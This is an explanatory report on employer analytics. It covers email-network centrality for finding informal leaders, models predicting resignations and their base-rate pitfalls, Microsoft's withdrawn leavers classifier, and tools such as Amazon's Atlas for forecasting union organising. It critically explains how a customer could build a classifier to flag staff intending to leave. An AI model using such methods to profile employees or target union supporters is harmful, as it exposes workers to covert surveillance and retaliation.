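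Before building the network model, the researchers tested which information identified people's roles. Four centrality scores, which measure a person's position in the network, together reached an F1 score of 0.47. Email subject lines alone reached 0.75, and adding centrality raised that to 0.77 at best. The topics people wrote about were a much better guide to their roles than network position, which matters for current AI assistants because they can read messages as well as count them.

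Researchers still often test their methods on Enron's emails. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) trains a graph neural network on 6,599 Enron addresses, though to spot emails that try to trick staff rather than to find informal leaders or groups.

### Central people and influential people

All these studies scored their models against formal roles or reporting lines. An informal leader's title doesn't show that they lead, so a model that reproduced the org chart perfectly would never find one. Any informal leaders a model did pick up would be among the people it wrongly labeled as managers, along with others whose jobs involve a lot of email.

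*Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (Hardin, Sarkis and URC, 2014) ranked 156 Enron employees on six centrality measures and listed the top ten on each. Legal staff took 25 of the 60 places. Jeff Dasovich, who handled relations with state governments, appeared on five lists. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, appeared once, in seventh place for betweenness, and Jeffrey Skilling, the other executive most associated with the company's collapse, never appeared. Legal specialists who wrote to one another took most of the top places on the eigenvector lists, because each one's high score raised the others'.

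Hardin and colleagues conclude that the rankings reflect how people functioned in the email network and reveal little about managerial importance. They also note that an employee who forwards one announcement to the whole company gets the highest possible degree. Microsoft has a few such people, who email tens of thousands of colleagues in a month.

People with real authority can also leave little trace. In the Polish company Nurek and Michalski studied, managers were often not at the centre of the network. Nurek and Michalski suggest that some managers don't need much email, some use other channels, and some have assistants who write for them. When an assistant writes for a manager, the assistant gets the manager's score.

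Carla's place in her own firm's network is ambiguous in the same way. People in the warehouse, sales and personnel write to her about overtime, so she would have high betweenness even if none of them liked dealing with her. An analyst could compare her with other payroll clerks to remove the part of her score that comes from the job, but a firm of 200 may have only one. A better test would be whether people still write to her after she moves to another post. Few employers would wait that long, and the survey that Quintane and Kleinbaum recommend for measuring influence would be quicker.

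Some research does connect influence with network position. Knaub and colleagues (2018), cited in the 2025 study of replacements, found that most of the people named as leaders by their colleagues at an educational organisation were hubs. This supports looking for leaders among central people, but it doesn't show that most central people are leaders. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm of 200 has ten informal leaders and that eight of them are among its 40 most central people. The precision of a list of those 40, meaning the share of listed people who are leaders, would be only 20%. The other 32 might be assistants, coordinators or managers.

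*ENTLORE* (2026) tests whether AI assistants can work out unstated relationships in an organisation from its documents. It counts an inferred relationship as a correct answer only if it is backed by a stated rule, supporting evidence and a person's approval. It uses looser associations to suggest candidates and to create plausible wrong answers.

### Overload, silos and reorganisation

Employers have ordinary reasons to run the same calculations, and some don't involve influence. For example, a company may want to find overloaded employees, and someone who gets 300 messages a day is overloaded whether or not they influence colleagues. Kasper and Chan recommend centrality for this purpose but report no case in which it helped.

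The evidence is better for silos, parts of a company that rarely talk to each other. Zuzul and colleagues compared the same months in 2019 and 2020 and found that modularity, a measure of how siloed a network is, rose after the pandemic sent office staff home. At Microsoft it rose from 0.807 in February 2020 to 0.820 in March, compared with a change of about 0.001 between the same months a year earlier. People also moved between groups more, so a list of who belonged to which group went out of date faster. The study included only organisations with more than 2,000 email accounts, because a few people changing their habits can shift the score in smaller networks. A modularity figure for Carla's firm would be much less reliable.

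Edge and colleagues used workgroup maps in hundreds of briefings for executives, many of whom were surprised by them. They showed results for whole groups and hid individuals' contributions because they thought "any metrics used to target or evaluate individuals are unlikely to be acceptable". They worried that individual scores would create prejudice and that people would start chasing a good score. However, the public package returns a row for each person.

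Microsoft has also described using network analysis on its own reorganisation in autumn 2023, when it moved several engineering teams to another part of the company. Microsoft's *Measuring change* reports that these teams spent less time with old colleagues and more with new ones, as planned, and that none of them became insular. This is a documented use, but the account comes from the seller and measures only contact, so it can't show whether the engineers worked any better. The analysis also flagged some other teams as insular, but the analysts found that most of these kept to themselves because their work required it.

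## Predicting who will resign

Predictions about who will resign are easier to check than predictions about who leads a group informally, because personnel files eventually show who resigned and no log shows who the informal leaders are. Researchers can take old messages, mark the people who later left and look for what set them apart. Employers have a financial reason to want such predictions. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (Liu and Ge, 2025) cites an estimate that each departure costs a firm about $15,000.

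### Why contact might change before someone leaves

Liu and Ge build on job embeddedness theory, which holds that people stay in a job because of their links to others, their fit with the work and the place, and what they would sacrifice by leaving. Of these three, a workplace graph measures only the links, and it measures them roughly.

An employee who has mentally left may start fewer conversations and may have to prompt colleagues more often to get an answer. But *Forecasting Managerial Turnover through E-Mail Based Social Network Analysis* (Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which employees whom many colleagues approached about work became more inclined to quit. It also cites studies in which people at the edge of a network left more often than people near the centre, so losing a central position may be a warning.

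The departure of close colleagues is another possible signal. Each departure removes one of an employee's links at work, and the person who left may pass on news of a better job. In 1986 David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter found that resignations at fast-food restaurants clustered among employees who held similar positions and talked to one another. Finally, employees who are about to leave may start to write less like their colleagues, because matching the way others write takes some effort and they may stop making it.

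All of these changes can also have other causes. Carla's messages to the warehouse could halve because her duties changed, even if she has no plans to leave.

### Position in the network

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Promotion and resignation in employee networks*, studied all 104 employees of Beijing Strong Union Technology, a Chinese company with an internal social platform. Of these, 25 had resigned and 12 had been promoted by the end of 2013. The researchers built one network from work actions, such as commenting on a colleague's post or downloading a colleague's file, and another from who followed whom.

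People who resigned had fewer links in both networks. The most reliable signals were having few followers and a low k-shell index in the work network. The index measures how long a person remains in the network as software repeatedly removes the least connected people. The researchers think people at the edge leave because they feel unappreciated and lonely, but had no data on feelings.

The paper mislabels accuracy, the share of all employees whom a model classified correctly, as "precision". As the researchers point out, guessing that nobody resigned would be right 76% of the time. They also fitted and scored their models on the same 104 people, which makes any model look more accurate than it is. The paper doesn't adjust for the fact that someone who quits after two months has had less time to gain followers than someone who has stayed three years.

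Gloor and colleagues studied a larger sample of 866 managers at a global services company with more than 65,000 employees. Over 18 months from October 2013, 111 of them left. The researchers had only the senders, recipients, times and subject lines of emails. They scored each manager's position in the network and counted "nudges", the number of messages it takes to get a reply.

The managers who left had lower closeness centrality, meaning that they were, on average, more steps away from others in the network. They also exchanged fewer nudges with colleagues. The number of contacts, betweenness and reply times did not distinguish them from the managers who stayed. A model using closeness alone scored 0.28 on a measure of fit where 0 means that it predicts no better than the overall rate of leaving. Adding nudges, tenure and time since the last promotion raised the score only to 0.32.

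Predicting that no manager would leave would have been right 87% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many managers its model would have flagged or how many of those left, and the researchers did not test the model on managers whose data had not been used to build it. The leavers' mailboxes also covered less of the 18 months than the stayers', which may account for part of the gap in closeness.

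The company asks managers for three months' notice, so Gloor and colleagues looked separately at the fifth and fourth months before departure, when a manager might have decided to leave but not yet told anyone. Compared with their own earlier email, departing managers gained contacts in those two months, moved closer to the centre of the email network, and had to chase colleagues more often for replies. Gloor and colleagues suggest that the managers may have been looking for another post inside the company or trying to part on good terms.

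An alarm triggered by falling centrality would therefore have missed these managers when a warning was useful. *Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* wrongly cites the study as showing that managers' centrality often declines before they resign. An alarm for rising centrality might do no better. Gloor and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison only for people who left, so it can't show how many managers become busier for two months and then stay for years.

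### Drifting language

*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) used the full text of emails as well as the addresses. It analysed 10.24 million internal messages among 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology company between 2009 and 2014. The company's records distinguished the 56 people who chose to leave from the 68 it pushed out.

The researchers wanted to measure how closely a person writes like the colleagues they correspond with, whatever the topic. They sorted words into 64 categories of style and content, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. For each person and month they worked out what share of the categorised words fell into each category, once for the emails sent (O) and once for the emails received (I). The gap between the two is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

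JS = ½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M)

M is the average of O and I, and the sums run over the categories. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. A person's "cultural fit" is −log(JS), so a higher number means a closer match.

Suppose there were only two categories, "we" and "I", and that Carla's colleagues use "we" 60% of the time when they write to her. If she uses "we" 50% of the time, JS is 0.007 and her fit is 4.9 (using natural logarithms). If she drops to 30%, JS rises to 0.067 and her fit falls to 2.7.

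At the technology company, the writing of people who stayed grew steadily more like their colleagues'. People the company later dismissed fit in poorly from the start. Those who chose to leave were indistinguishable from matched colleagues until about halfway through their time there, when their fit began to fall. The pattern held when the researchers compared each person's writing only with their own earlier writing.

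An employer could not use this as it stands, because the researchers placed every leaver on a scale from 0 (the day they joined) to 1 (the day they left), and the halfway point can be found only once the leaving date is known. An analyst watching Carla's fit slip in March would have to decide whether she had passed her midpoint or was having a bad month. The researchers did try one forecast based on each newcomer's first six months. Newcomers who adapted quickly had a lower risk of dismissal, but fast adaptation did not significantly predict who would resign.

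### Whether departures spread

The evidence on colleagues' exits comes from a much larger group and does not involve messages. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues, 2025) uses the public register of people licensed to work in Hong Kong's finance industry, which shows who worked where and when. It covers 121,883 professionals at 4,979 firms. The study links two people if they worked at the same firm at the same time, whether or not they ever spoke.

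When more than 30% of a person's peers had left within six months, that person was 23% more likely to leave. This increase is relative, so it raises the average monthly departure rate among the professionals from about 2.3% to about 2.8%.

The researchers call this contagion, but a shared cause would produce the same figure. If a bank closes its Hong Kong office, employees there leave at the same time as their peers without influencing one another. The register records when a job ended, but not whether the employee resigned or was dismissed. Krackhardt and Porter's restaurant study is better evidence for influence because they asked who talked to whom, though it concerned a very different kind of work.

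AlKetbi and colleagues tested their models properly. For each of 169 months, they trained on earlier months only and then predicted who would leave next. Their best model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for a model without network information. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model's average precision, which is higher when leavers are near the top of its list, was 0.038. A random order would score about 0.023, the monthly rate of leaving.

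The paper reports a 30% gain from network information, but that figure comes from comparing two different algorithms. With the same algorithm, adding network data raised average precision from 0.0295 to 0.0356, or about 21%. Peers' departures carry some information about who will leave next, but almost everyone on a list drawn up this way would be staying that month.

### How many flagged people would really leave

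Suppose a firm of 1,000 people has a model that catches 70% of the employees who will leave and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. This would be a respectable model by the standards of the studies above. Its precision, the share of flagged people who really will leave, depends on the base rate, the share of all employees who will leave:

precision = (0.7 × base rate) / (0.7 × base rate + 0.2 × (1 − base rate))

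| | 100 people will leave | 10 people will leave |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers flagged | 70 | 7 |
| Stayers flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Precision | 28% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy of the model | 79% | 80% |
| Accuracy of guessing that nobody leaves | 90% | 99% |

Both columns use the same model. When leavers are rare, even a small error rate among the stayers can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. For half the flagged people in the right-hand column to be real leavers, the model could wrongly flag only 7 of the 990 stayers, an error rate of 0.7% instead of 20%.

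Both columns can describe the same firm. If 100 people leave in a year, only about eight leave in a given month, so the left column applies to predicting who will leave this year and the right column to predicting who will leave this month. Employers would like to know which month someone will leave. The right column also applies to any other trait that only one employee in a hundred has.

Published accuracy figures can hide all this. *A Social Network Analysis Approach to People Analytics* (Zylka, 2024) includes a study of a neural network trained on a year of email from 3,952 managers at an international consulting firm. The network classified 80.0% of managers correctly and identified 84.4% of the leavers, and 74.5% of those it predicted would leave did so. These figures are consistent only if about 45% of the managers in the test were leavers, far more than leave a typical firm in a year.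 The researchers probably included extra leavers, a common practice, so that the network had enough examples to learn from.

The same numbers imply that the network wrongly flagged about 24% of the stayers. At a firm where 10% of managers leave, its precision would be about 28%, the same as the invented model in the table and far below 74.5%. That is still nearly three times the precision of picking names at random, and it may be the best published result from email.

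### Flight-risk scores and the leavers classifier

Companies call an employee's predicted likelihood of resigning a "flight risk" score. In 2019 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, said that the company's AI could predict with 95% accuracy which of its employees were about to quit. She did not explain how it worked. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of staff who usually leave and the period the predictions covered, because at a firm where 5% of staff leave, predicting that nobody will leave is also 95% accurate. Her statement is good evidence that IBM scored its own staff, but not that the scores were any good or that they drew on who wrote to whom.

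Outsiders can seldom check claims about predicting resignations. Qin, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) that privacy law and trade secrecy keep employee datasets closed, and that many published studies don't discuss gender or race, so nobody can test whether the models are fair. Some predictions don't need the employer's data. Liu and Ge use public career profiles to forecast departures, partly so that recruiters can approach people who are likely to move.

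Microsoft planned a more direct method, a "leavers classifier" that would detect messages explicitly expressing an intent to leave (*Communication Compliance*, 2022). It was meant for the compliance staff who look for harassment and rule-breaking in company messages, and it would have hidden usernames from them by default. The stated purpose was to prevent data theft by departing employees.

On 31 May, Microsoft (2022) told administrators that a preview of this classifier would begin in late June. On 28 July it thanked them for their feedback and announced that it would not go ahead with it. It kept its plans for the other classifiers announced at the same time, including those for corporate sabotage, money laundering and stock manipulation.

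Microsoft has not brought back the leavers classifier. Its published list of built-in classifiers, as of May 2026, includes sabotage, money laundering, stock manipulation and unauthorised disclosure, but not employees leaving. Microsoft does sell a feature for later in the process. Its *Security policy violations by departing users* (2021) describes a feature that looks for security breaches around the date of a person's resignation or dismissal.

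A customer could probably build a replacement. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* explains how to teach the software to recognise a new kind of content from sample documents, and how to use the result in monitoring messages. Resignation letters would be obvious samples. According to *Enriching Insider risk management with Communication compliance as an indicator* (2024), matches from a customer's own message policies, which can cover email, Teams and Copilot, can also feed into Microsoft's tool for spotting risky employees. Microsoft's pages don't describe any customer using these features to find people who want to leave.

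Unlike a network score, such a classifier would depend on what employees write at work. It would flag someone who types "I've accepted the offer" into a company chat, and it would probably be right about such people more often than a centrality score would. It would miss anyone who shared the news only on their own phone.

### What employers do with a prediction

The mildest use of these predictions is to offer flagged employees an incentive to stay. Suppose the firm in the table's left column gives each of its 250 flagged employees a $2,000 bonus, at a total cost of $500,000. If a departure costs $15,000, the bonuses pay for themselves only if they persuade at least 34 of the 70 real leavers to stay. In the right-hand column, the bonuses would cost $410,000, and even keeping all seven leavers would save only $105,000. A cheaper response, such as a conversation about workload, could make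 sense at much lower precision, and the 180 flagged employees in the left column who were staying anyway would lose nothing by it.

A manager might instead pass over a flagged employee for promotion or training, thinking it a waste to invest in someone who is about to leave. If the prediction is wrong, the employee is harmed and may never learn that a score existed. Some groups may also be harmed more than others. At the technology company that Srivastava and colleagues studied, women chose to leave at nearly twice the rate of men, after allowing for age, department and early language. A model trained on that company's records could learn to give women higher scores, and managers who withheld promotions from high scorers would then hold women back because of what earlier women had done. The problem will not arise everywhere. In Hong Kong, AlKetbi and colleagues had an AI model guess gender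 and country of origin from people's names, and these contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

Either response changes the outcome that the model was predicting. An employee who loses a promotion has a new reason to leave, and if they do, the prediction counts as correct. If an employee accepts a bonus and stays, the prediction counts as a mistake, even if they would have left without the bonus. After a year of this, the firm can no longer judge the model's accuracy from its data, and retraining on those data makes the problem worse. The usual remedy is to leave a random share of flagged employees alone and see how many resign, which is awkward for an employer who believes the scores. None of the studies above tested what happened when managers acted on a prediction.

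Gloor and colleagues call their method an effective tool for human-resources departments, but say they don't encourage managers to target individuals. They would rather managers reflected on their own patterns.

### Other employers and later years

A model that works at one company may not work at another. Yuan and colleagues say their conclusions may hold only for small firms and may not apply to other industries or cultures. Gloor and colleagues think similar results are plausible wherever people work mainly by email, but they warn that close ties can have the opposite effect in some workplaces. In fast-food restaurants, where turnover is high, strong ties to colleagues may make people more likely to leave.

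Most employers also have too few resignations to train their own model. Carla's firm of 200 might lose 20 people in a year, fewer than the 25 resignations in the Chinese study, and some of those will have left because they moved house or fell ill. A vendor could pool data from many customers, but it would then have to assume that a drop in messages means the same thing in a law office and a warehouse.

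Models also tend to predict less well over time. AlKetbi and colleagues found that average precision fell from about 0.045 in 2010–2012 to about 0.031 in 2023–2024, even though they kept retraining on new data. They attribute the decline to a maturing market in which people no longer leave in waves. Workplace data have a further weakness because they also change when employees switch communication tools. The managers in Gloor's study worked before Teams existed. If a company moved its conversations from email to chat, everybody's email network would shrink in the same few months, and a model trained on earlier years could wrongly predict a mass resignation.

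## Predicting and detecting union organising

Researchers can check a forecast of resignations against personnel files, but they have no such record of a union drive. In the United States, workers usually begin by signing cards in support of a union, and a secret ballot often follows, so an employer may never learn who supported the union.

The usefulness of a prediction also depends on whether an employer is looking for union sympathisers or organisers. *Workplace Networks and the Dynamics of Worker Organizing* (Shepherd, Roskill and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which almost half of non-union private-sector workers in the United States said they would vote for a union, although only about 6% of the private sector is unionised. A model that looked for sympathisers would have to flag about half the workforce. People who recruit their colleagues are much rarer, so a list of suspected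 organisers would have low precision, like a forecast of who will resign this month.

### Friendship and a failed union vote

In 1992, David Krackhardt published an account of a union that tried to organise a firm on the American West Coast and lost the vote. The firm had 36 employees and installed information systems for its clients. Krackhardt asked the staff who went to whom for advice about work and who was friends with whom.

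Krackhardt argued that the friendship network explained the union's defeat better than the advice network did. The advice network showed whose knowledge people needed to do their jobs. Backing a union was riskier, and he thought people made that decision with colleagues they trusted.

Shepherd and colleagues summarise a 2003 version of the study. The union's main contact and spokesman was the most active person in the drive, but his colleagues considered him a "loose cannon" and "not one of the guys". The organisers never directly approached the person at the centre of the friendship network, who also had the most accurate idea of who was friends with whom, and that person did not take a leading part.

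This was one vote at one firm, and Krackhardt explained the result afterwards. The union might have lost even with the popular employee on its side. If he was right, though, a workplace graph measures the less useful of the two networks, because contact through work resembles the advice network more than the friendship network.

### Network-driven organising at Walmart

Shepherd and colleagues tested a related idea on a much larger scale, using data from OUR Walmart, an association of Walmart employees that campaigned over working conditions but did not seek union recognition. Its paid organisers wrote a note after each conversation with a worker. The researchers had 81,020 of these notes, from about 120 store campaigns between 2010 and 2015. They measured a campaign's success by the number of workers' signed membership cards, each of which committed the signer to pay $5 a month.

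The researchers wanted to know whether organisers did better when they concentrated on well-connected workers. They built a network for each store, counting a tie between two workers whenever a note about one mentioned the other's name. They then calculated each worker's degree or eigenvector centrality. To measure how much attention organisers gave each worker, they counted the notes about that worker. They left out notes that recorded a relationship, because those notes would have raised both the worker's centrality and the count.

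The measure, which they call network-driven organising (NDO), is the correlation between the two rankings within a store:

NDO = Corr(Rank(centralityᵢ), Rank(notesᵢ))

Suppose the notes cover six workers, listed from most to least central, and organisers had 10, 6, 8, 3, 2 and 1 conversations with them. Ranking them by conversations instead swaps only second and third place, so the score is 0.94. If the ranking were fully reversed, with organisers talking most to the least central workers, the score would be −1. Across the real campaigns, scores ranged from −0.50 to 0.56 and averaged −0.02, so the typical team talked to central workers no more than to anyone else.

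Campaigns with higher NDO scores collected more cards. The researchers modelled the logarithm of the number of cards signed, allowing for factors such as the number of conversations, the length of the campaign, and local income and union membership. The coefficient on NDO was between 0.72 and 1.08 in the main models, so a campaign scoring 1 would be expected to collect roughly two to three times as many cards as a similar campaign scoring 0.

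No campaign came near a score of 1, however. At a coefficient of 1.07, a more ordinary improvement of one standard deviation (0.21) would raise the number of cards by about 25%, or about three more at the median store, which had 13. A few supporters can still matter. Shepherd and colleagues calculate that when unions won recognition votes in American retail between 2017 and 2024, the average margin was 14 votes.

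Such a correlation could arise even if the organisers' strategy had no effect. If a popular worker at one store happens to like the campaign, organisers will talk to her often and her friends will sign, whatever the organisers planned. The researchers tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, an outside influence that should affect the result only by changing the behaviour under study. They used the regional team's habits, predicting each store's NDO score from the average score of the other stores the same team covered. A popular worker at one store can't affect the average for the others. They then checked whether stores with higher predicted scores had more cards.

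The estimates from this method were more than twice as large as the earlier ones, but very imprecise. They are also valid only if the teams had no other advantages. The team in southern California had a leader with years of experience as a union organiser, who may have been better at many parts of the job. The researchers use these estimates to indicate the direction of the effect, not its size.

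They also compared two stores where organisers put in similar effort:

| | Pico Rivera, California | Federal Way, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' notes | 1,448 | 1,350 |
| Workers the organisers were in contact with | 170 | 326 |
| NDO score | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Cards signed | 118 | 83 |
| Share of known workers who signed | 38% | 25% |

At Pico Rivera, organisers noticed that a worker the researchers call Dora Avila could persuade colleagues who had turned them down. They recorded 138 conversations with her over two and a half years. At Federal Way, a worker called Eleanor Bernard brought three colleagues out to meet organisers on their breaks, and some people would talk only to her. The organisers recorded six notes about her, and by the last she opposed the organisation. The researchers acknowledge that Dora may simply have been more willing than Eleanor.

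The networks in this study also differ from the ones software draws. They show relationships as organisers understood them, and some ties exist only because an organiser invited two people to the same meeting. One Federal Way worker had the highest centrality in the store after he gave organisers information about 56 colleagues, so his score may reflect his helpfulness to the organisers as much as his standing with his colleagues. The study is good evidence that working through people who seem well connected helps organisers. It does not test whether an employer could find the same people, most of whom probably sent few emails at work, in a log of emails.

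### Tools that became public in 2019 and 2020

Employers have built tools to anticipate organising, and details of several have reached the public through leaks. Most of these tools assess places.

The exception was a Google tool, which is the closest of these tools to a workplace graph because it worked on calendar events. In October 2019 Bloomberg reported that Google was adding an extension to the web browser on employees' computers. According to a memo by employees, the extension would automatically report anyone who created a calendar event with more than 10 rooms or more than 100 participants. The employees believed that management wanted early warning of attempts to organise. Google called these claims about the tool's operation and purpose categorically false. It said the extension was a response to calendar spam, showed a pop-up reminding people to think before adding a meeting to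 many calendars, and did not collect personally identifiable information.

Both sides agree that Google made an extension that reacted to large meetings. The employees' claims about whether it reported anyone and why Google wanted it remain allegations. Even by their account, the tool applied a single rule to large meetings and did not map who knew whom. It would also have flagged people organising large events unrelated to union activity, such as a retirement party.

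Business Insider reported in April 2020 that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, was scoring each of its 510 stores on the risk of unionisation and showing the results on a heat map. The score used more than two dozen metrics, covering the local area (such as the distance to the nearest union office and the unemployment rate), the store (including staff turnover, sales and workers' compensation claims) and staff opinion, taken from surveys. Whole Foods replied that it recognised employees' right to decide whether they wanted a union, and that it agreed with the overwhelming majority of them that a direct relationship with the company was best.

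The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American campaign group, lists employee loyalty, racial identity and reported safety violations among Whole Foods' metrics. Business Insider described the racial metric as an index of each store's diversity, with low diversity counting as a risk. This is a troubling way to assess a workplace, but it does not score individual employees by race, as EPIC's wording could suggest.

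Later in 2020 Recode, a technology news site, published details of a confidential Amazon memo about software called the geoSPatial Operating Console. Staff wanted to use it to collect and map information about what they considered threats to the company, including unions, crime and weather. They listed about 40 kinds of data, about half of which concerned unions or employee issues such as mandatory overtime and safety incidents.

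One item on the list was a "Union Relationship Map", which the memo did not define. It could have meant a map of relationships among workers, or a map of which unions work with which local groups. The other union items, such as the presence of local chapters, make the second reading somewhat more likely. The memo is good evidence of what Amazon's staff wanted to buy or build, but weaker evidence of what they used.

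Rebecca Givan, a labour professor at Rutgers University, told Recode that Amazon was behaving like most employers that want to stay non-union, except that it already used data collection and analytics in everything it did. Amazon's public argument against unions was that it wanted to communicate directly with its employees.

### Amazon's Atlas model

Much more is known about a later Amazon tool because of a labour dispute in Canada. In July 2025 the British Columbia Labour Relations Board allowed Unifor, a private-sector union, to represent workers at an Amazon warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, without a vote, after finding that Amazon had interfered with the union's earlier attempts to organise there. Amazon is challenging the decision in court.

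Unifor then filed further complaints and asked the board to consider four internal Amazon documents, which Amazon used partly to train managers. Sagan (2026), in *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, reports that Amazon objected to the documents as "legally irrelevant". In May 2026 the board ruled that Unifor could not use them because its original complaints had not raised training. Since the ruling was about relevance, it neither confirms nor undermines what the documents contain.

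By then Unifor had the documents and could share them with journalists. Fong (2026) reports in *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* that Amazon had produced them in public hearings and that no order sealed them. The documents describe a model called Atlas, and Amazon has since commented publicly on how it works. Atlas therefore falls in the strongest of the report's four grades, for uses documented in the employer's own records.

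Atlas forecasts labour unrest at each Amazon site from what the company calls "hundreds of data points". Rosenblum (2026) gives the fullest published list. Amazon puts in:

- the training employees have completed, their length of service, and staff turnover
- injuries, from first-aid cases to serious incidents
- temperatures inside and outside the building
- local minimum wages and other economic conditions
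- how close the site is to another workplace with union activity
- workers' feedback about managers, including answers to questions that appear on their screens every day
- comments on the Voice of the Associate board, Amazon's internal message board for staff, and on outside forums including Reddit

Atlas uses AI to pick out common phrases in the comments. It also counts the positive and negative reactions to each comment. Amazon tells managers that this lets them "look around corners to identify developing themes".

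Amazon separately logs any organising activity that managers notice and gives each event a severity score. The severe events include workers signing union cards, taking demands to management as a group, protesting, calling in sick together and stopping work.

The output for each site is what Amazon calls a Labor Continuity Score, which runs from 100 to 900. A lower score means that Amazon expects more trouble. Amazon also sorts sites into five tiers, and Tier 5 means "no immediate perceived risk". Fong reports that Amazon thinks labour activity is possible at Tier 3 sites and expects Tier 2 sites, which score between 200 and 300, to move into Tier 1.

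In one place Amazon says Tier 1 means that "future activity is imminent". But according to Fong and the labour journalist Alex Press (2026), in *Amazon’s Organizing Map*, Tier 1 consists of sites where workers are already signing cards or a union is campaigning. Fong adds that the mathematical model moves sites in and out of Tiers 2 to 5. Amazon therefore seems to put sites in Tier 1 because of what managers have seen, and to use forecasts for the lower tiers.

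### How well the scores predict

Amazon used data from 2024 to list 16 Tier 1 sites in the United States, Canada and Britain, and workers at many of them were already known to be organising. Workers at a Tier 1 warehouse in Pontiac, Michigan, had gone on strike in July 2023. The list also included the warehouse in Coventry, England. Breese (2026) notes in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* that workers there had held the first strike against Amazon in Britain in January 2023, and that their union, the GMB, lost a recognition vote there by 28 votes in July 2024.

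Tier 2 is a better test. The lowest-scoring Tier 2 site in the documents was a warehouse in Riverside, California, with a score of 223. According to press reports, workers there have since walked out three times, most recently in September 2026. That supports the model, but it is only one site. Judging Atlas would require knowing how many other Tier 2 sites saw organising, and how many sites in Tiers 4 and 5 did. Amazon has published neither figure. Another Tier 2 site, in Bessemer, Alabama, had already held two union votes before Amazon compiled the data, so anyone could have identified it as a likely site for organising from its history alone.

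Some of the inputs look weak for telling sites apart. Over the three months Amazon analysed, comments on its Voice of the Associate board were mostly negative in every region it tracked, so a negative tone can't distinguish the regions. The subjects of the complaints varied more. Amazon recorded complaints about women's restrooms at a site in Portland, favouritism by managers at one in Chicago, and music playlists and noise at one in New Jersey. In 60% of North American regions, the leading topic was how process assistants, hourly staff who help to supervise others, treated workers.

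An employer who acts on these forecasts makes them harder to check, as with predictions of resignations. If Amazon fixes the restrooms in Portland and nobody there organises, the warning will look like a false alarm. If it sends in managers who annoy the workers, those managers may provoke the organising that was forecast.

### What a low score can lead to

Amazon tells staff they can use the tiers to decide on staffing and resources. Rosenblum reports that the company's spreadsheet rated the threat at four Tier 1 sites high enough to justify a "rapid response" team, which travels to sites where workers are organising.

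Unifor had been organising at the Delta warehouse since June 2023, and its drive became public that autumn. Press, drawing on the labour board's 2025 decision, writes that Amazon sent its Rapid Response Team in February 2024. Managers from elsewhere in Canada and from the United States talked to workers one at a time, and absent employees got phone calls that Amazon described as wellness checks. Amazon said the team was there to identify and deal with workplace concerns. The board found that the union campaign was a factor in sending the team and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the organising drive.

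After Unifor applied for certification a second time, in May 2024, Amazon tried to increase the number of employees at the warehouse, which diluted the union's share of support. It then looked for more work for the new staff. Managers discussed sending an extra 400,000 items through the building, which they thought would justify fifty more hires.

These findings come from an official body, so they are stronger evidence than the leaked documents. They don't show that an Atlas score caused any of it, since the drive at Delta was already public. But they show that an employer can act against a whole site without identifying any supporters. When a union wins or loses by a few dozen votes, fifty new employees could change the result.

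### Managers and informal leaders

Amazon's training documents include an instruction to find particular people, which Atlas, as far as anyone has described it, does not provide. Sagan reports that Amazon asks staff to look for "informal leaders" and talk to them often in the hope that they will volunteer useful information. Amazon adds that "this group can also be leveraged to share facts" about the union and the company. Fong reports that the company tells managers not to concentrate on employees who will never change their minds.

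Amazon teaches managers to find out what workers think by talking with them. It tells managers to learn workers' names, ask about their families, and remember details such as a daughter's soccer game. It gives them scripts for one-to-one talks but advises them not to sound scripted. It also treats regular meetings, walks around the site and even birthday parties as chances to hear workers' views.

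The training also teaches managers the acronym TIPS for what they must not do during a union drive: threaten, interrogate, promise or spy. In one example, a manager overhears workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's, a restaurant chain, and Amazon warns the manager not to suddenly decide to eat there for the first time. Amazon also tells managers that the rules differ by province. It expects managers in Alberta and Ontario to voice the opinion that unions are not the best choice for its employees, because the law there gives employers more freedom to say so. Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesman, told Sagan that the company had followed the law, but he did not answer questions about specific passages.

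Union organisers also look for workers who influence their colleagues. Shepherd and colleagues quote the organiser Jane McAlevey, who called these workers "organic leaders", whether or not they were enthusiastic about the union. Another organiser, Kristin Warner, told McAlevey that they are "almost never the workers who most want to talk with us".

If Warner is right, a tool that collects complaints and counts reactions will mostly identify people who like to speak up, and they may not be the people others follow. The spokesman at Krackhardt's firm was loud and committed, but his colleagues didn't follow him. Someone's influence also doesn't show which side they are on. At Carla's firm, the warehouse crew might well listen to her about a union because they already rely on her about overtime. She could be for it, against it, or mainly concerned with getting the overtime sheets on time. Amazon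 planned to use informal leaders to pass on its own message, which assumes that many of them can be won over.

### Site scores and the people behind them

Amazon denies that Atlas is surveillance of individuals. A spokesperson told Breese that "this is site/building level activity only". The company says it does not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership, or any personal data. It says it uses Atlas to learn where employees need more support and to deal with the issues they raise.

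The published descriptions of Atlas's output fit the first part of that statement, since every score is for a building. The complaints about restrooms and shifts fit the last part, because an employer could fix those problems. The list of severe events fits that part less well, because a worker who signs a union card has not obviously asked Amazon for support. Michael Newman, a British employment lawyer, pointed out to Breese that Amazon's leadership treats higher scores as "better", which he took as a sign that it sees unions as bad.

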